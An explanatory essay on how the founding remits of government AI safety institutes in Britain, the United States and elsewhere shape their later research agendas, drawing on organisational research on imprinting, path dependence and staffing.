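# How a new institution's founding remit shapes which AI harms it later studies

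## What a founding remit is, and which AI institutes have one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Other governments followed, and by July 2026 an international network of these institutes had ten members, including Japan and Kenya. The governments at Bletchley worried above all about the most capable models. They feared that these models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that people might lose control of them.

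Suppose a government sets up an office of this kind to test models for dangers such as bioweapons. Its founding instructions may determine whether, three years later, it also studies AI discrimination against job applicants or the effects of long hours with a chatbot on children. Or those instructions may matter little compared with the people the office hired, the tests it built, the access companies gave it and the wishes of the next minister. Researchers who study organisations distinguish between *imprinting*, where an organisation keeps features of its founding period after conditions change, and *path dependence*, where early choices make the same choices more likely later. The oldest AI institutes turned three in November 2026, so they can show only early signs of either.

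### Remit and working agenda

A *founding remit* is the written statement of tasks and risks that a government gives a body when setting it up. The *working agenda* is the set of risks on which the body spends staff, money and publications, whether or not its remit names them. The working agenda takes longer to find out than the remit, because the evidence is scattered across job adverts, test results and papers.

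The harms fall roughly into two groups. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass casualties or irreversible loss, for example from an AI-aided biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. *Societal harm* is harm spread across many people through ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, manipulation, emotional dependence, and loss of work.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) records that the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit used "frontier" in nearly this sense. The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also mentioned disinformation. The word "frontier" limits a remit to certain models but, unlike "catastrophic", doesn't limit which harms it covers. A body with a frontier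 remit can therefore study whether the newest chatbot manipulates its users, but it would have trouble justifying a study of the ageing algorithm that a welfare office uses to flag fraud, however many people that algorithm hurts.

In Britain, the AI Safety Institute's remit and working agenda differed from the first months. In the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2 November 2023), the UK government promised that the institute would test new frontier models before and after release and explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. An overview published the same day (UK government, 2023) gave the institute a more abstract mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI improved quickly or unexpectedly. Biased software surprised few specialists by 2023, so the mission leans towards new capabilities, while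 the press release covers nearly every risk.

The early tests were much narrower than the press release. According to Araujo and colleagues, the institute had examined four things by May 2024: whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they could supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that humans might struggle to control, and whether users could get round their safeguards. The safeguard tests included illegal and toxic output, but none of the four areas of testing measured bias.

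But tests are only part of a working agenda. The AI Safety Institute's third progress report, in February 2024, announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join to lead its work on societal impacts. By December 2026, its Human Influence team had run dozens of studies, with over 80,000 participants, on how AI systems change people's beliefs and behaviour, according to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). So "a start in catastrophic risk" is a fairly good description of the first British tests but a poor one of the founding text.

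Drafters also shape a remit by what they leave out. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce whose jobs, besides safety, included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Ministers kept those two jobs in the science department and moved only the safety research and evaluations into the institute (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023), so the institute began without a duty to promote the technology it tests.

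### The first wave, and what has changed since

Araujo and colleagues wrote the best-known description of these bodies in October 2024, though it is already out of date. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical bodies inside government that had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy in general, and had no regulatory powers. They thought the lack of powers was an advantage on the whole, since it kept the institutes small, expert and out of some political fights. The American institute was especially small, with about a dozen staff and $10 million, compared with dozens of researchers and around £100 million in Britain. With so few people, it had to leave most harms unstudied, whatever its remit.

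They also found three functions.

- *Research.* British staff worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, and released their testing software, Inspect, for others to use.
- *Standards.* The American institute drafted guidance for developers on limiting the misuse of powerful models.
- *Cooperation.* The British institute led the work on an international report on the science of AI safety, which 30 jurisdictions had commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

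The mix of work varied a good deal between institutes. Only Britain's had published substantial results from its own tests by then, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

| Jurisdiction | Founded | Name | Parent department | Founding remit in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Cabinet Office; at first the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI by testing frontier models and studying their risks |
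| United States | November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI) | Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support coordination around it |
| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute* | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | Survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and create standards |
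| European Union | Early 2024 | AI Office* | European Commission | Carry out the EU's AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models |
| Singapore | Funded in 2022, designated an AI safety institute in 2024 | Digital Trust Centre* | Infocomm Media Development Authority, which announced the designation | Existing research centre, redirected towards safety and evaluation |

*This is the name Araujo and colleagues recorded in October 2024. The American remit is the set of goals in the "strategic vision" of May 2024, six months after the institute launched.

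Canada and France had also started bodies by October 2024, but these had published too little for Araujo and colleagues to analyse. The European office differs from the others because it enforces a law covering the whole AI market, and safety testing is one of its several jobs.

The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the first change, which removed "safety" from the title and came with a new emphasis on the potential of commercial AI, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The second change followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". A month later the trade press was calling the centre "recently renamed". NIST's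 page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now carries the new title above a news item that still uses the old abbreviation. Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some federal agencies also still write "AI".

Britain's AI Security Institute has changed its name once and seems to have moved departments as well. The government's page for the institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, and the two bodies jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) in October. The institute's own website still listed it as a directorate of the science department, where it began.

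Of the traits that Araujo and colleagues listed, the focus on "safety" has held up worst, at least as a label. When British ministers replaced the word with "security" in February 2025, they also removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's scope, as Kore and Dhawan note in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The network of institutes has also dropped the word and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The lack of regulatory powers has held up better, as the British institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

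### What the institutes test, and when

Testing is central to all three functions in the 2024 description, and most of it is *capability evaluation*, which tests what a model can do rather than studying the harm it causes in use. Testers may give a model a long set of questions, or give it tools and see how far it gets with a task on its own. They may also look for *uplift*, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the American centre. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually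 answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

A score of this kind is indirect evidence of uplift, because it comes from marking a model's answers, not from watching what a novice can do with them. NIST has since published a draft on how to evaluate uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI" is the new official abbreviation.) When Scale asked which area of national security to start with, the government picked chemistry. The centre is currently instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. A chemistry test fits those instructions easily, while a test for biased hiring advice would have been harder to justify.

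*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation of a model by an outside body before its public release. The British government made this the institute's first task in 2023, and the institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun. Such testing depends on companies giving access to their models. Kore and Dhawan write that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had obtained promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Araujo and colleagues suspected that the institutes' place in government helped, because a company that refused might face tougher rules later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but say the arrangement rests on the companies' goodwill. In the United States, Fortune (2026) reported, an order of June 2026 set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for national security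 risks for up to a month before release.

In a month of testing before release, researchers can find out whether a model will explain a dangerous synthesis, but not what a year of daily conversation with it does to a lonely teenager, because no teenager has yet used it that way. They can learn part of this from experiments on volunteers, as the British studies of persuasion did, but that is a different kind of work and needs different staff.

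Critics had raised a version of this worry by 2024, and Araujo and colleagues treated it as a problem of specialisation. Some researchers argued that evaluations cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many settings where people use it. Others complained that a focus on safety would make their countries less innovative and competitive. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish an order of priorities, explain why some problems come first, and indicate what would come next. They also defended the narrow focus, arguing that the agencies that already oversee particular sectors are better placed to handle AI's effects there, while frontier models change so fast that they need a dedicated team.

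That defence is reasonable, but only if the other agencies do their share. Some division of labour existed at the start. NIST ran a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, outside the American institute, and the British science department had its own Central AI Risk Function. So if discrimination is missing from an institute's agenda, the government may still be studying it elsewhere. But those other teams do not automatically get the access to the newest models before release that the institutes negotiated for themselves.

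## How founding choices persist in organisations, and how they change

The first institutes negotiated early access to new models within months of opening, for the tests they had in mind at the time. Such choices can have effects long after the people who made them have left. Sociologists and economists have studied these effects since the 1960s, mostly in private companies, and they know more about which founding features last than why. The reasons matter for a remit. If an institute keeps to its first agenda only because the people who wrote its remit still run it, the agenda will probably change when they leave.

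### Imprinting

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the idea of imprinting in 1965. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) attributes to him two explanations of why founding features last. They may still work well, or no competitor may be forcing the organisation to drop them. A government institute seldom has competitors, so an outdated feature could survive longer there than in a company.

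*Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) quotes the usual definition of imprinting, which comes from the organisation scholars Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013). Imprinting occurs when an organisation goes through a short period in which its surroundings influence it unusually strongly, develops features during that period that reflect those surroundings, and keeps those features even after the surroundings change significantly.

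The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a government sets up an office to test AI models for bioweapon risk, and ten years later the office is still doing so, under ministers who worry about bioweapons as much as the first ones did. Its continued focus on bioweapons is not evidence of imprinting, because little around the office has changed.

Marquis and Tilcsik also allowed for several sensitive periods in the life of one organisation. Founding is one, but a later upheaval can make the organisation open to influence again. For a public institute, that upheaval might be a change of government or a move to another department. A remit that ministers rewrite in the second year could then influence the institute as strongly as the original.

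Favero and colleagues complain that researchers use the idea loosely. Many show that an early feature of a company goes together with a later one, but leave out what happened in between. Victoria Johnson was one of the few who tried to follow the process, in a 2007 history of how the Paris Opera began. She found that the founder selected and combined existing elements, while powerful outsiders helped or obstructed the work. Founding remits probably come about in a similar way. Ministers, officials and advisers argue over the wording, and the text may reflect their bargain as much as the fears of the time.

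A 1989 finding by Boeker, which Favero and colleagues also describe, bears more directly on agendas. Companies that began with one dominant strategy tended to keep it, depending partly on which department had gained influence at the start. This was research and development in companies that set out to be first to market, and operations in those that set out to be cheapest. It also depended on how much of the company the founding managers still owned. Nobody owns shares in a government institute, but an institute can have a dominant department. If the first large team runs tests for dangerous chemistry, it has good reason to defend those tests when someone proposes to spend the money on something else.

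### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

Some of the most detailed figures on imprinting come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology companies in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Every company had at least ten employees and was no more than ten years old when it joined the sample. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) report in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that the researchers asked a founder of each company whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present.

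They coded the answers on three dimensions: what would attach employees to the company (interesting work, a sense of belonging, or money), what the company would look for in recruits (skills, long-term potential, or cultural fit), and how it would control their work (through colleagues, professional norms, formal procedures, or direct supervision). These dimensions allow 36 combinations, but slightly more than half of the founders fell into five. Under the "bureaucracy" model, for instance, employees come for interesting work, and the company hires for skills and controls their work through formal procedures. Under the "commitment" model, employees stay because they feel they belong, and the company hires for cultural fit and relies on colleagues to oversee one another's work.

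In *Building the iron cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) used the data to study why some of these companies built up more management and administration than others. Companies with bureaucratic founders later had more of it than otherwise similar companies, and the gap was widest against companies whose founders had held the commitment model. Companies with a larger share of women in the first year had less. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, a company with 25% more women had about 80% as much management.

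Hannan and colleagues found that the founder's original model predicted how much administration a company had when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's model did not. This also addresses a concern about the method, since founders were recalling ideas from years before and might have adjusted their memories to fit what the company had become. If people had been tailoring their answers in that way, the chief executives' descriptions of the present should have fitted the present better than the founders' recollections did.

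However, a large minority of the companies departed from their founder's model within ten years. In the 2006 analysis, founder and chief executive fell into the same category in 94 of 156 companies (60%), including 48 in which neither held one of the five main models. By another count in the same paper, 49% of the companies had changed model rather than 40%, presumably because this count also includes changes within that mixed group. Of the 49 founders who held the "engineering" model (interesting work, hiring for skills, control by colleagues), 25 had a chief executive who shared it and 12 had one who preferred bureaucracy.

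Hannan and colleagues followed the companies until June 2001 and counted 28 failures among the 154 for which they had complete information. Changing the founding model roughly tripled the rate of failure, but hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference. The researchers had recorded the changes before the failures happened, so the failures could not have caused the changes, although some hidden weakness might have caused both. Their explanation is that a new model breaks the expectations employees had when they joined about how the company would treat them.

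The failures complicate the evidence for imprinting. If companies that change their model are more likely to disappear, the survivors will have kept their founding models more often than companies in general. This selection effect is much weaker in government, where a minister who dislikes an institute can give it a new name and new instructions, and its budget may continue as before. The reaction of employees probably carries over better to AI institutes. Jobs were easy to find in Silicon Valley at the time, so people who disliked a new model could leave, and AI researchers who dislike a new remit can often do the same.

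The Stanford project also measured how founders meant to employ people, which is quite different from what an institute chooses to study. Hannan and colleagues argue that companies regularly change products and leaders without losing their identity. But they also argue that when an organisation depends on expert staff, its existing staff may limit what it can produce. Their example is universities, where professors with permanent posts largely determine what can be taught.

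### Path dependence

*Path dependence*, Sydow and colleagues argue, produces a lasting feature that nobody could have predicted at the start, because it emerges from a series of later choices that reinforce one another. An imprinted feature is there from the start and survives. Researchers often use the terms interchangeably. *The road taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) described strong path dependence in how companies employ people, and the 1999 paper used the same language for the effect of founders' models. By Sydow and colleagues' stricter definition, a founder's model is an imprint, since the founder had it in mind from the beginning.

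The difference between imprinting and path dependence matters when a remit is broad. An institute whose founding text covers a long list of risks might, ten years later, work almost entirely on chemical weapons because its first three hires were chemists. That focus would be a result of path dependence that began with the hires, and the text would have left little imprint.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1985. Early events gave this layout a lead, each new user gave others more reason to adopt it, and technically better layouts never seriously threatened it. The economist W. Brian Arthur formalised the idea in 1989. His theory is based on *increasing returns*: the more often people choose an option, the more they gain by choosing it again. Arthur listed four properties of such processes: nobody can predict the outcome, several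 outcomes are possible, people eventually cannot switch, and the result may be worse than an alternative they passed up.

Sydow and colleagues object that these properties do not all hold at the same time, so they divide the process into phases. People can still switch early on, when the outcome is unpredictable, but not later, when it has become predictable.

- *Preformation.* The organisation has many options, though its history already makes some more likely than others. A decision then sets off a process that reinforces itself. The decision need not be small or random: the VHS video format beat a technically better rival after its maker deliberately secured an agreement with Hollywood studios.
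- *Formation.* Each repetition of the choice makes the next repetition more attractive. Other options are still open, but they become harder to take.
- *Lock-in.* One pattern dominates, and even newcomers follow it. In organisations this is rarely total. People keep some room to vary what they do, which Sydow and colleagues compare to a corridor.

They describe four mechanisms that can drive the middle phase, all of which could operate in the bioweapons-testing office. *Coordination effects* arise when a shared rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. If every team reports its results in the same format, a team whose work doesn't fit that format will have trouble comparing its results with others'. *Complementarity* means that some things are worth more together than apart. A secure laboratory, biologists with security clearance and a channel to the intelligence services would each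 be less useful without the others. *Learning effects* make the tenth biology test cheaper and better than the first, while the first study of lonely teenagers would start from nothing. Through *adaptive expectations*, people do what they expect others to do. Biologists apply to the office because they expect to find other biologists there, and psychologists look elsewhere.

Some of these mechanisms are harder to undo than others. Sydow and colleagues think that coordination effects can weaken fairly quickly once people are confident that everyone else will switch too. Learning effects last longer, because skill in one field seldom transfers to another. A new line of work may need a subsidy for some time before it can compete with the old one, even if it is the better choice in the long run. An institute that wants to study a new harm should therefore expect the first studies to look expensive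 and rather poor compared with its established tests.

Government bodies may be especially prone to path dependence. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is murkier than a market: goals are complex, it is hard to tell which action caused which result, and the pressures that correct mistakes are weaker. A company that makes the wrong product loses customers, but an institute that tests for the wrong danger may not find out for years. Sydow and colleagues accept that this murkiness makes path dependence easier, but argue that something must also make each repetition more rewarding than the last.

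Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch set a high standard of proof for path dependence. An investigator has to work backwards, first showing that the organisation is stuck, which includes showing that it can't take up a better alternative, and then identifying the mechanism that reinforced the pattern. Money already spent isn't enough, since otherwise every investment would create path dependence. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), they add that path dependence is the exception among organisations and that most routines never develop it.

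Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that path dependence is a marginal phenomenon. Other critics say the theory leaves too little room for people who deliberately change course. Sydow and colleagues reply that people make choices in every phase of path dependence, and that a lock-in would fade if they stopped repeating the pattern. They also note that outsiders with enough resources can intervene even when insiders cannot. A minister is the obvious example for a public institute.

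### An urn of projects

The *Pólya urn*, a simple model from probability theory, helps show how self-reinforcement affects an agenda. Arthur used a version of it. The numbers in the illustration below are invented and don't describe any real institute.

An institute begins with five projects, four on frontier risks and one on other harms. Whenever it starts a new project, it picks one of its existing projects at random and adds another of the same type. Projects never end. The chance that the next project is about frontier risks is therefore 4/5. If it is, the frontier share rises to 5/6, and if it isn't, the share falls to 4/6. The expected share after one draw is

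4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at its founding level of 80% indefinitely, even though nobody consults the remit.

But that is only an average. Each institute settles at its own share, which depends on its early draws. The agenda in the distant future is like a stick divided into five pieces, one for the descendants of each original project. In this model, the pieces' lengths are distributed as if someone had cut the stick at four random points. If the last piece belongs to other harms, the frontier share runs from the start of the stick to the furthest cut. Other harms therefore end up in the majority only if all four cuts fall in the first half, which has a probability of 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. By the same reasoning, frontier risks end up with more than 95% of the agenda in nearly one case in five.

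In the urn model, an early intervention also changes the long-run mix more than a late one. Suppose a minister orders five extra projects on other harms. If the order comes at the start, the mix goes from four frontier projects and one other to four and six, and the expected long-run frontier share falls from 80% to 40%. If it comes when the institute already has forty frontier projects and ten others, the same five projects lower the expected share only from 80% to 73%.

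The outcome is different when reinforcement is stronger than proportional. Suppose each type's chance of getting the next project is proportional to the square of its number of projects, perhaps because a large team attracts funding out of proportion to its size. With four projects on frontier risks and one on other harms, frontier risks have a 16 in 17 chance of getting the next project. As long as other harms get no new projects, their chances on successive draws are 1/17, 1/26, 1/37 and so on. These shrink so quickly that their infinite sum is only about 0.28, and the chance that the institute never starts another project on other harms is about 76%. With proportional reinforcement, the chances are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the institute is certain to start another project on other harms eventually.

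Under the squared rule, one type must eventually take every later draw, even if other harms get a few more projects first. The same odds arise if each type grows independently and a type with *n* projects waits an average time of 1/*n*² for its next one. All of a type's waits then add up to a finite total, so it gains an unlimited number of projects in a limited time. Once one type has done this, the other's number of projects stays fixed. With proportional reinforcement, the average wait is 1/*n* and the waits add up to infinity, so neither type ever reaches that point. When reinforcement is weaker than proportional, the two types tend towards equal numbers, and the founding advantage fades.

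Self-reinforcing early choices could preserve an agenda's founding mix, let one topic crowd out the rest, or gradually lose their influence. The outcome depends on how strong the reinforcement is, which no one has measured for an AI institute. The urn model can't supply that measurement, because whoever builds it chooses the rule for reinforcement. Sydow and colleagues make this point about Arthur's version, and in 2020 they knew of no simulation of how self-reinforcement arises. Real projects also end, and a test that no longer challenges the newest models does little to attract further work.

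### How founding features change

Some researchers do not expect founding features to last. Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) discuss the evidence for persistence alongside a long line of work on how new companies adapt as they grow and conditions change. Some of the more useful research covers both persistence and adaptation.

De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, observed a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders left soon after starting it. The founders' imprint persisted because the staff kept reinforcing it. New leaders and outside pressures also reshaped it, and over time both its function and the ways it showed changed. De Cuyper's doctoral thesis, *Doing Good while Making Profit* (2016), which seems to draw on the same case, describes how the venture's original character attracted people who identified with it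 and then altered it by bringing in their own ideas.

This is one small organisation, so it can't tell us how often imprints change in this way, but it suggests that researchers should specify what they expect to last. An institute might keep its founding topic, or it might keep a method and apply it to new topics. Staff who have learned to run controlled experiments on whether a chatbot helps a novice in the laboratory could run similar experiments on whether it changes how people vote. Someone looking only at the list of topics would then conclude that the imprint had gone, even though the methods had persisted.

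Favero and colleagues list four possible outcomes for an imprint, drawn from earlier reviews. It can persist, perhaps with a new function; grow stronger, such as when the organisation learns; decay, such as after a change of management or poor results; or merge with later imprints into something new. They add that people inside an organisation argue over its past. Managers who want to keep the old agenda and managers who want to replace it may both appeal to what the founders intended, and both can quote a broad or vague remit in support.

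Political scientists have described change in public institutions in more detail. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2005 that scholars had paid too much attention to sudden breaks, and that institutions often change a great deal through small steps. In 2010, Thelen and James Mahoney developed the argument and distinguished four kinds of change, which the bioweapons-testing office can illustrate.

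*Layering* adds new tasks to old ones. For example, the office keeps its biologists and opens a second team to study children's use of chatbots. Layering is attractive when an old task has powerful defenders, because nobody has to win an argument against them. It also lets an agenda widen while the founding topic keeps its lead. In the urn with proportional reinforcement, when an institute grows from five projects to a hundred, the expected share for frontier risks stays at 80%, but projects on other harms grow from one to an expected twenty.

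*Conversion* means using existing structures for new purposes. For example, ministers leave the office's remit unchanged, but its managers decide that "threats to national security" include the mass manipulation of voters. They can then use the existing budget and staff for a task that the people who wrote the remit may never have considered.

*Drift* happens when the rules stay the same while the world changes. If the office's remit is limited to frontier models, it covers a shrinking share of AI's harms as cheap older models spread, even though no one decided to narrow it.

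*Displacement* replaces the old rules. A new government withdraws the remit and issues another.

Mahoney and Thelen expected the kind of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rules can block it and how much freedom people have in interpreting those rules. When defenders are strong, reformers add new rules on top of strict ones (layering), while loose rules tend to drift. When defenders are weak, reformers replace strict rules and convert loose ones to new purposes. A body that ministers set up without a statute has few defenders who can block a new remit, so conversion should be common if its remit is also loosely worded. A body whose tasks are written into detailed legislation should change more by layering. These are tendencies, and one determined minister can bring about a different kind of change.

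### Rival explanations of a stable agenda

Suppose an institute was given a founding remit to work mainly on catastrophic risk and still does so several years later. The remit may be the reason, but there are at least three other explanations. The founders may still have influence, whether or not they consult the remit. The sponsor, usually a minister or a department, may still want the same focus. Or the technology may still pose the same danger, so any sensible institute would study it.

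Managers may still treat the founding remit as an instruction, or the remit may have determined the first hires and tests, which now sustain the agenda without it. The table shows the result to expect if only one explanation were true and only one thing changed.

| What keeps the agenda stable | The founders leave | A new sponsor leaves the text alone | The danger recedes | Only the text changes |
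|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers still follow the remit | Agenda stays | Agenda stays | Agenda stays | Agenda changes |
| The remit determined the first hires and tests | Stays | Stays at first | Stays at first | Stays at first |
| The founders' influence | Changes | Stays | Stays while they resist | Stays |
| The sponsor's wishes | Stays | Changes | Depends on the sponsor | Stays |
| The danger itself | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays |

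In practice, several possible causes of a change in agenda often occur together. A new government may replace the director, rewrite the remit and cut the budget in the same month. If the agenda then changes, almost any of these could explain it. An unchanged agenda is more informative, because the old remit, director and sponsor can no longer be maintaining it. The remaining explanations are the danger itself and the self-reinforcing effects of the first hires and tests.

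An institute's agenda could survive the founders' departure and still owe more to them than to the remit, because founders often choose people like themselves. Favero and colleagues cite research by Beckman and Burton (2008) which found that experienced founders tend to attract experienced managers, so that the later leadership resembles the first. It helps to look for cases where the remit and the founders' interests differed. For example, the remit might cover discrimination when the founders had never worked on it. If the institute ignored discrimination from the beginning, the founders' interests are the better explanation. If it studied discrimination anyway and went on doing so, the remit probably had some influence.

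The best evidence that an institute's agenda reflects more than its sponsor's wishes is a programme that continues after the sponsor loses interest, as when an institute cuts other work to fund a programme its minister no longer mentions. A stable share of projects is much weaker evidence. If a sponsor wants four in five projects to be about frontier risks every year, whatever the institute did before, the agenda will settle at 80%, which is also the average result of the urn with proportional reinforcement. A steady 80% at one institute therefore fits both explanations. Comparing several institutes with identical sponsors could in principle distinguish them, because the institutes would all end up near 80% if they were following their sponsors, but would scatter according to the accidents of their first years if their agendas were self-reinforcing. This is hard to do in practice because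 there are only about ten institutes in the world, all with different sponsors.

An institute may keep studying the same harm because the threat is growing, which is a good reason to continue. This explanation is probably the hardest to rule out. Such persistence doesn't meet Sydow and colleagues' test for path dependence, which requires a better alternative that the organisation is unable to take up. University groups and charities offer a useful comparison because they follow the same technology without the same remit. If they move towards the same risks at about the same time as the institute, the technology is enough to explain its focus. If they take up a new harm within months while an institute with comparable money and access takes years, something inside the institute is slowing it down. The delay alone wouldn't show whether the cause was the wording of the remit, the skills of the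 staff or a minister's instructions, but internal budgets and rejected proposals might.

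## Staffing: how a remit selects people, and how people then select problems

Rejected proposals seldom become public, but job advertisements do, and they record what kind of person an institute wanted at a given time. A remit could influence an agenda through the staff in four steps:

1. Managers translate the remit into job descriptions.
2. The people who fit those descriptions come mostly from a few research communities.
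3. Once hired, they propose projects of the kind they know how to do.
4. Those projects need more staff, so managers write the next job descriptions to suit them.

Managers need the remit only for the first round of hiring. The public record covers hiring fairly well but contains little about who proposes which problems. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Research Engineer* advertisement promises "freedom to pursue research bets" and says that talented recruits will "own important problems early". This suggests that staff choose many of their own problems, but recruitment advertising is weak evidence.

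### Whom the institutes have looked for

Britain's AI Security Institute took many of its senior people from companies that build frontier models. Its website lists a chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, until recently the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. The staff came from British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is roughly where one would expect a government worried about national security and the most capable models to recruit.

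Lower pay than industry offers probably strengthens the selection. British staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty". People who give up that much money are likely to care about the institute's stated purpose, so a remit may select for conviction as well as skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has recruited top technical people very effectively despite the salaries.

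In December 2025, NIST in the United States invited AI experts to express interest in working at its centre (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The table compares that call with two British job advertisements with June 2026 deadlines, one for the Societal Impacts engineer and one for the AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant* post in the Human Influence team.

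| Hiring round | Essential | Disciplines named |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, general call | Expertise in one of the fields named | Software engineering, AI research, cybersecurity, biosecurity, computational and structural biology, measurement of AI systems in use |
| British Societal Impacts team, research engineer | Python, plus data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development | As a bonus: social or political science, economics, cognitive science, criminology, security studies, AI safety |
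| British Human Influence team, research assistant | Experience of experiments on people, advanced statistics, coding | Computer science, data science, computational social science, human–computer interaction, psychology, cognitive science |

The American list covers the whole centre but includes no psychologists, economists or other social scientists. The only bias mentioned in the call is foreign political bias in AI models. By then the founding remit was no longer in force, and the centre was hiring for seventeen tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The call is therefore good evidence that an institute's instructions determine whom it looks for, but these instructions were less than a year old.

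The British advertisements call for skills well outside the founding disciplines. A psychologist who has run large trials would fit the Human Influence post better than most chemists or security engineers. The Societal Impacts post is less of a departure, because an engineer with no training in social science could get it and a criminologist who can't write production code could not. But one engineering post doesn't represent a whole team, and the successful candidate would work alongside research scientists who may well have social science training.

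Neither British advertisement mentions discrimination or fairness. The simpler explanation is that ministers had removed bias from the institute's scope in February 2025. The staffing cycle could also explain the omission, since nobody in the first teams had been testing for bias.

Meanwhile the AI Security Institute kept recruiting for its original subjects, so the new teams are a case of layering. It advertised for managers to run its work on chemical and biological risks (*Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, deadline July 2026) and on cyberattacks and autonomous AI (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, deadline August).

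Summerfield's career at the institute suggests that the staffing cycle can also widen an agenda. Two years after he joined as a cognitive neuroscientist, he was research director, and the institute was advertising for psychologists and cognitive scientists who could run experiments on people. It is unknown whether he influenced the wording of the advertisements, but the cycle would produce this kind of sequence, because an outsider hired in the first months can start a second line of work for which the institute then recruits more people.

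### How separate the research communities are

Where the first recruits come from matters more if research communities rarely mix. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between AI safety researchers, who work on keeping powerful systems under control, and AI ethics researchers, who work on bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of these papers (9.5%) used keywords from both fields, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics.

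Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of the links between co-authors connected people on the same side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

The 83% figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to receive the same label automatically. The statistical check doesn't correct for this because it reassigns the labels at random, which breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their work.

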